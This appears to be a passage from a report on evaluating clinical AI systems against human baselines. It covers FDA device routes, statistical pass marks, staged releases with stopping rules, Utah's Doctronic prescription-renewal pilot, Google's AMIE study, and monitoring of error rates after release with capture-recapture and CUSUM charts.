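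The first aim could exclude a car that was safer than the average driver but less safe than a careful one, even if it would save lives. The department accepts some loss of this kind but rejects a still higher standard, arguing that nobody has defined one and that it would delay the cars and their benefits. A proposed United Nations regulation uses nearly the same wording, so a stricter British rule would also put extra demands on manufacturers.

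The department decided against a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British trials are too small to give statistically significant results, human crash rates vary by road type, and collision records are incomplete. The draft therefore lists behaviors that an examiner can test, such as responding to hazards and adapting to the weather.

Clinical evaluators face the same shortage of data and could also test behaviors, such as whether a chatbot asks a caller with a headache about a recent fall. But good behavior in a test doesn't prove a low rate of severe errors, so the department also plans to check the fleet's safety every year. It cites Waymo's own peer-reviewed research, which found that its cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million driverless miles. No clinical chatbot has a comparable figure for deaths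 or lasting injuries.

#### Medical devices and generative AI for mental health

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires reasonable assurance that a medical device is safe and effective, and weighs the device's benefits against its risks. FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a briefing for its advisers, describes three routes to market.

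| Route | Kind of device | What the maker must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Low to moderate risk, similar to an existing device | Substantial equivalence, meaning that it is as safe and effective as the existing device |
| De Novo | Low to moderate risk, with no similar device | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, often under special requirements |
| Premarket approval | High risk | Safety and effectiveness on its own evidence |

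The FDA's 510(k) route compares a new device with another device rather than with a clinician. The first device of a new kind can't use that route, but later ones can claim equivalence to it. If the first AI therapist the FDA authorized were mediocre, its competitors might only have to match it. The standard for the first device is therefore especially important.

As of September 29, 2026, the FDA's list of AI devices held 1,614 authorizations, none of them for a generative AI product for a mental health condition, according to *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (Moen, 2026), a status page by an app vendor. Most mental health apps are sold as wellness products, which the FDA doesn't review, so a person in crisis may well be using a chatbot that has never had to meet any of these standards.

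In November 2025, the FDA asked its advisers, whose views are not rules, about a hypothetical AI therapist for adults with depression. The patient in the scenario had refused human therapy, so the alternative was no therapy. Even so, the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records that the advisers doubted whether people on a waiting list would be a suitable comparison group. For a version that would diagnose and treat people without a clinician, they discussed requiring trials to show that it does as well as a device with human involvement. They were also more comfortable with its use for mild symptoms than for moderate or severe depression.

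In August 2026, the FDA again raised the question of what to compare a device with, in a discussion paper on all medical devices that use generative AI. One option, as quoted by Digital Health Insights, is "a panel of qualified clinicians whose consensus reflects the applicable standard of care". That would set a high standard, but it risks confusing an answer key with a human baseline. The FDA couldn't tell whether a device was better or worse than individual clinicians unless clinicians took the same test.

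The law firm Covington, in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), reads the FDA's paper as a sign that the agency won't create a separate standard of evidence for generative AI. Under the proposed framework, risk depends on how far the software directs or takes action and how harmful a wrong answer could be, but the framework doesn't specify how much evidence each level of risk would require. The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards, which is a cautious version of the argument that delaying release leads to deaths.

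In *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, its page about the paper, the FDA stresses that the paper is neither guidance nor policy. The comment period closed in October. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the agency received hundreds of comments and still plans to develop a policy.

### Turning a standard into a pass mark

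For a system that would replace staff, the most defensible standard is the severe-error rate of competent clinicians, counting only errors that reach patients. The system should also have to provide better care than its users would otherwise get, and any group that would get worse care from it should keep access to a human clinician.

Such a bar needs no separate margin for sampling error if the evaluator requires the system's 95% upper bound, not just its measured rate, to fall below the human rate. Suppose competent nurses miss 1% of emergencies. In a test with 1,000 independent emergencies, the AI system may miss at most four, or 0.4%. In a test with 10,000, it may miss about 83, or 0.83%. A developer who wants credit for a small advantage therefore needs a large test. The nurses' 1% is also an estimate and needs the same care. A further margin makes sense for problems that a larger sample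 can't reveal, such as test cases that are easier than real calls.

For a system that serves people who otherwise have no help, the main test should be whether it improves on what they would have without it. Matching competent clinicians should be a goal for later versions. A ceiling on severe errors is most useful here, because almost any system can look better than nothing. A crisis chat that usually helps but sometimes encourages a user to attempt suicide shouldn't pass just because its users had nowhere else to go.

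However, the ceiling has to be a number. No test can prove that a chatbot will never encourage suicide, though a regulator might want to demand this.

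## Checking the comparison during a staged release

No realistic test before release can show that an AI system makes severe errors in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases. By the rule of three, that would take about 30,000 cases without a severe error, and those cases would have to resemble the patients the system will be used on after release. A staged release lets evaluators collect that many cases from real patients while limiting how many people an unsafe system can hurt.

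### Three stages and a rule for stopping

In the first stage, a clinician approves each of the AI's outputs before it takes effect, so an error reaches a patient only if the clinician misses it. In the second stage, each output takes effect immediately and a clinician reviews every case soon afterwards. In the third, clinicians review only a sample of cases.

Reviewing cases afterwards works better when there is time to correct an error. A physician who finds a wrongly renewed blood thinner the next morning can phone the patient, usually before the pills have done any harm. But if a chatbot tells a man with a heart attack to rest, a nurse who reviews the case the next morning may be too late. A triage chatbot therefore needs a longer first stage than a system that renews prescriptions.

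Suppose the first stage covers 3,000 cases and the AI makes no severe errors. Its true rate could still be 0.1%, which would mean 30 severe errors in a second stage of 30,000 cases. A stopping rule reduces that number. If nurses make severe errors in 1 case in 10,000, the evaluator might return to the first stage after the AI's eighth severe error. An AI with the same error rate as the nurses would have only about a 1% chance of reaching eight within 30,000 cases. An AI with ten times their rate would typically reach eight after about 8,000 cases.

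The evaluator has to set the rule in advance, as with the limit in a test. The rule should also state who decides whether an error was severe and how much of the review starts again when the developer changes the model.

Sampling in the third stage finds few rare errors. If a service handles 100,000 cases a year and makes ten severe errors, a random 10% sample has a 35% chance of including none of them. Reviewers should therefore sample the most dangerous kinds of case more heavily and look for harm in other ways too.

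### Utah's prescription-renewal pilot

In January 2026, Utah let the company Doctronic use an AI chatbot to renew prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls it the first state-approved program in the country in which an AI system legally takes part in renewal decisions.

The patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software checks a national prescription database and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in her health. It then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It can't start a new drug or change a dose.

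The program covers about 190 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression, but no controlled substances or injections. The original list also included blood thinners and flecainide, which treats an irregular heartbeat. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which runs the pilot, proposed removing flecainide in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). It also proposed that the chatbot ask about signs of bleeding before each renewal of a blood thinner, and that patients on these drugs see a physician at about day 90. One drug has since come off the list, according to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical licensing board.

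The signed contract, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* (2026), sets out three phases.

| Phase | Patients | Review by physicians |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Other accounts describe the phases differently. Fortune (2026) reports that physicians review the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine, and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) also describes the limits as applying to each group of medicines. Reviewing 250 renewals per category is much stricter than reviewing 250 patients in total, which would average between one and two patients per drug.

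The accounts of phase two differ in the other direction. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fortune that the company would sample 10% of cases after the first 250. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also describes phase two as a 10% sample. If physicians reviewed all 1,000 cases and found no severe errors, they could exclude rates above 0.3%, but if they reviewed 100 and found none, they could exclude only rates above 3%.

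The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI and how often pharmacists ask for a physician's opinion. It doesn't include a severe-error rate or set a pass mark for any of the measures. The state can end the pilot at any time and for any reason, but no rule would require it to.

#### The licensing board's objections

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension. In its letter, the board complained that it had learned of the program only after it went live. It also objected on medical grounds that every refill requires a fresh judgment about doses, side effects, new drug interactions and whether the drug still works, and that without one, a patient might stay on an outdated treatment for years.

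The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argues that the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician reviewed every renewal in phase one. It also says that the AI must ask the same questions a physician would, and that the state can cancel the pilot if it misses its safety benchmarks.

The reply defends phase one well. The board's objection matters more for the later phases, when a patient could receive the drug before any physician had looked at the case. Whether the state should allow that depends on the evidence from phase one and on benchmarks that have no published thresholds.

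### Why the agreement rates differ

Doctronic and the state have published several figures for how often physicians agree with the AI. They count different things.

| What the figure counts | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Treatment plans that matched clinicians' plans in 500 urgent-care cases before the pilot | 99.2% |
| Recommended renewals that the first or second physician found appropriate | 97% |
| Recommended renewals that the first physician found appropriate | 91% |
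| All the AI's decisions that the first physician agreed with, including escalations | 85% |

The 99.2% comes from a study of urgent care, so it isn't evidence about renewals. The 91% and 97% come from the state's data sheet on the first five months, as described in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and by Fierce Healthcare. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. The first reviewer agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. A second physician reviewed those and agreed with the AI on about two-thirds, which raised total agreement to 97%.

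Reviewing only the disagreements can only raise the agreement rate. If a second physician had also checked the 91% of renewals that the first approved, the second would probably have questioned some of them. If the two were equally strict, the second would have questioned about as many of these as he or she approved among the disagreements, or 6% of all renewals. Both physicians would then have approved 85% of renewals and both would have questioned 3%, an agreement rate of 88%. That is close to the AI's 91% and consistent with the state's slides, which report that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another.

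The last figure in the table includes the escalations. Physicians considered 69% of these appropriate and the other 31% overly cautious, so overall agreement was 0.72 × 91% + 0.28 × 69%, or about 85%. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more requests. That would help patients who waited unnecessarily, but it could also let through more unsafe renewals. After such a change, the earlier results would no longer describe the system in use.

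None of these figures is an error rate. A physician's request for a blood test doesn't mean that the renewal would have hurt anyone. The reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily have missed a problem that the AI never asked about. Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, point out that public documents don't show that the system has access to laboratory results or physicians' notes, and that its rules can't escalate a case based on data it doesn't have.

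### What 600 renewals can exclude

In October, the public radio station KUER published data that Doctronic had reported to the state. According to Nonalgorithmic, patients made 2,317 requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. The company reports no adverse events.

The 600 are at most 26% of requests, whereas the AI had recommended renewal in 72% of cases earlier in the year. The two percentages probably have different denominators. Many requests may have ended before the AI reached a decision, for example because the drug wasn't on the list or the patient gave up.

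Zero adverse events in 600 renewals would exclude a rate above about 0.5%, or 1 in 200. Seven months into the pilot, physicians were still approving every renewal before it went out, so most or all of the clean record comes from the AI and the physicians together, and the bound doesn't apply to the AI alone. If the physicians caught 90% of the AI's dangerous renewals, a clean record would be compatible with the AI making such errors in 5% of cases.

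The reviewers' findings are more informative about the AI itself. They flagged safety concerns in 13 renewals where both physicians disagreed with the AI. If these came from about 600 renewals, the rate is 2.2% (95% interval about 1.2% to 3.7%). These are potential errors, and some may have been minor. At about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that Doctronic had rated the disagreements up to then as no worse than "minor-to-moderate risk".

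The figures also cover very different drugs, and a clean record for allergy pills is little evidence that renewals of blood thinners are safe. The agreement sorts the drugs into at least nine classes, so 600 renewals average fewer than 70 per class. A class with 70 renewals and no adverse events could still have an adverse event rate of 4%.

#### The missing baseline for human renewals

The natural baseline is an average clinician renewing the same prescriptions under ordinary conditions, which are often poor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes in its memorandum how clinicians covering for colleagues work through queues of refill requests with little review of recent tests. Utah pharmacists can also give some emergency refills without asking the prescriber. The Office argues that requiring Doctronic to obtain full medical records would hold it to a standard that several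 existing services don't meet.

The Office admits that missing records matter most in long-term illness, which the pilot treats. The drug list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid drug that requires blood tests to use safely, even though the Office claims the list leaves out medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. The memorandum also calls for blood tests for people taking the diuretic chlorthalidone.

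For some patients, the alternative is no renewal. The memorandum cites an estimate that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and another that links 125,000 US deaths a year to people not taking their medicines as prescribed. Only some of those deaths result from trouble getting a renewal, so the second estimate doesn't measure how many lives the pilot might save.

The memorandum gives no error rate for human renewals, and without one nobody can tell whether 0.5% is reassuring. If clinicians made severe errors in 1 renewal in 10,000, a system that made them ten times as often would still have a 55% chance of completing 600 renewals without a severe error. Collecting 30,000 renewals at the pilot's pace would take nearly 38 years.

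Utah could get a useful baseline much sooner by measuring a more common error. It could mix renewals that clinicians in ordinary practices had approved with the AI's, and have two physicians review each one without knowing which group it came from. If both physicians would reject 2% of one group and 4% of the other, reviewing about 1,100 renewals from each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

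In March, *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reported no plans for an independent evaluation. The state has since taken a step toward independent review, and by November ten volunteer clinicians were reviewing the company's results.

Utah has also approved more pilots before that review is finished. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that they include acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (Lund, 2026) describes a three-stage pilot in which Nolla Health's AI will issue first prescriptions for acne. Doctronic's record is weak evidence that this pilot is safe, because Doctronic renewed only drugs that a clinician had already chosen.

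### Google's clinic study

Google used an even stricter first stage when it tested its chatbot AMIE at a Boston hospital. AMIE interviewed patients before urgent primary care appointments while physicians watched every conversation live. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that 98 of the 114 people who enrolled completed both the chat and the appointment. The physicians never had to stop a chat for the safety reasons set in advance, but with only 98 chats, the true rate of such stops could still be as high as about 3%.

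The physicians corrected or added to up to six chats and noted one made-up statement. Such corrections are worth counting because they are common enough to compare between versions. But the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether a nurse taking the same histories would have needed fewer corrections. The result is a good reason to run a larger supervised study, but not to remove the supervisors.

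### Finding severe errors after release

Once clinicians stop reviewing every case, a severe error can go unnoticed unless someone looks for it. Doctronic must report any adverse outcome "of which Participant becomes aware", but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy doesn't require it to contact patients and ask whether they've had one. A woman who bleeds after an AI system wrongly renews her prescription will probably go to an emergency department, where the staff may not know that an AI system renewed it.

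Incident reports undercount severe errors, just as hospitals' own systems missed about half of known harm events. Follow-up calls find more of these errors, but the patients who are hardest to reach may include those who died or are in the hospital. Linking the service's records to hospital admissions and death certificates can find these patients.

Some people on blood thinners bleed even when the prescription is right, so the evaluator needs a comparison group, as in the painkiller study. Here, that group is similar patients whose prescriptions a clinician renewed. Reviewers can then read the charts from both groups, without knowing who renewed the drug, and judge which bleeds a better decision could have prevented.

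Two incomplete searches can also give an estimate of what both missed. Suppose incident reports find 10 severe errors and linked records find 20, with 5 appearing in both. The linked records found half of the errors in the incident reports. If they also found half of all severe errors, the total is 40:

10 × 20 / 5 = 40

The two searches found 25 different errors, so both missed about 15 of the estimated 40. The estimate assumes that an error in one source is no more likely than any other to appear in the second. Usually it is more likely, because dramatic injuries tend to appear in both sources, and the true total is then higher than 40.

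### A chart that signals a rising error rate

Hospitals use a cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart to watch for rising death rates in surgery. The chart keeps a running score that rises after each death, falls slightly after each survival, and triggers a signal when it reaches a limit. The same method can monitor an AI system against a human baseline.

The hospital first chooses the baseline rate *p*₀ and a higher rate *p*₁ that it wants to detect. Each operation then changes the score by

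ln(*p*₁ / *p*₀) after a death

ln[(1 − *p*₁) / (1 − *p*₀)] after a survival

With a baseline death rate of 2% and a higher rate of 4%, each death adds 0.693 to the score and each survival subtracts 0.0206. The score never goes below zero, so a long run of good results can't hide a later problem.

Here is an invented series of operations with a limit of 3. Every patient not listed survives.

| Operation with a death | Score before | Score after |
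|---|---|---|
| 40th | 0 | 0.69 |
| 55th | 0.40 | 1.10 |
| 60th | 1.02 | 1.71 |
| 75th | 1.42 | 2.11 |
| 80th | 2.03 | 2.72 |
| 95th | 2.43 | 3.13 |

The score stays at zero through the first 39 survivals. The first death raises it to 0.69, and the next 14 survivals bring it down to 0.40. The sixth death takes the score past 3, and the chart signals. At the baseline rate, the hospital would have expected about two deaths in 95 operations.

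A lower limit gives earlier warnings but more false ones. With a limit of 3, a hospital whose death rate stayed at 2% would get a false signal roughly once every 3,400 operations. If the rate doubled to 4%, the chart would take about 300 operations on average to signal. Surgeons who take sicker patients would trigger more signals even if they operated just as well, so hospitals often adjust the score for each patient's risk. An evaluator of prescription renewals could similarly adjust for each drug's risk.

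The same chart would suit the Utah renewals that both physicians reject, since these also make up about 2% of the total. It would detect a doubling in their rate after about 300 reviewed renewals. For severe errors with a baseline of 1 in 10,000, detecting a doubling would take about 59,000 reviewed cases, including about 12 severe errors. If physicians reviewed only a random 10% of cases, the service would handle about 590,000 cases and make about 118 severe errors before the chart detected the doubling.

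The search for clinicians' errors must be as thorough as the search for the AI's. If evaluators took the clinicians' rate from incident reports that missed half of their severe errors, but found all of the AI's through linked records, the chart would show the AI making severe errors at twice the clinicians' rate even if it was just as safe.
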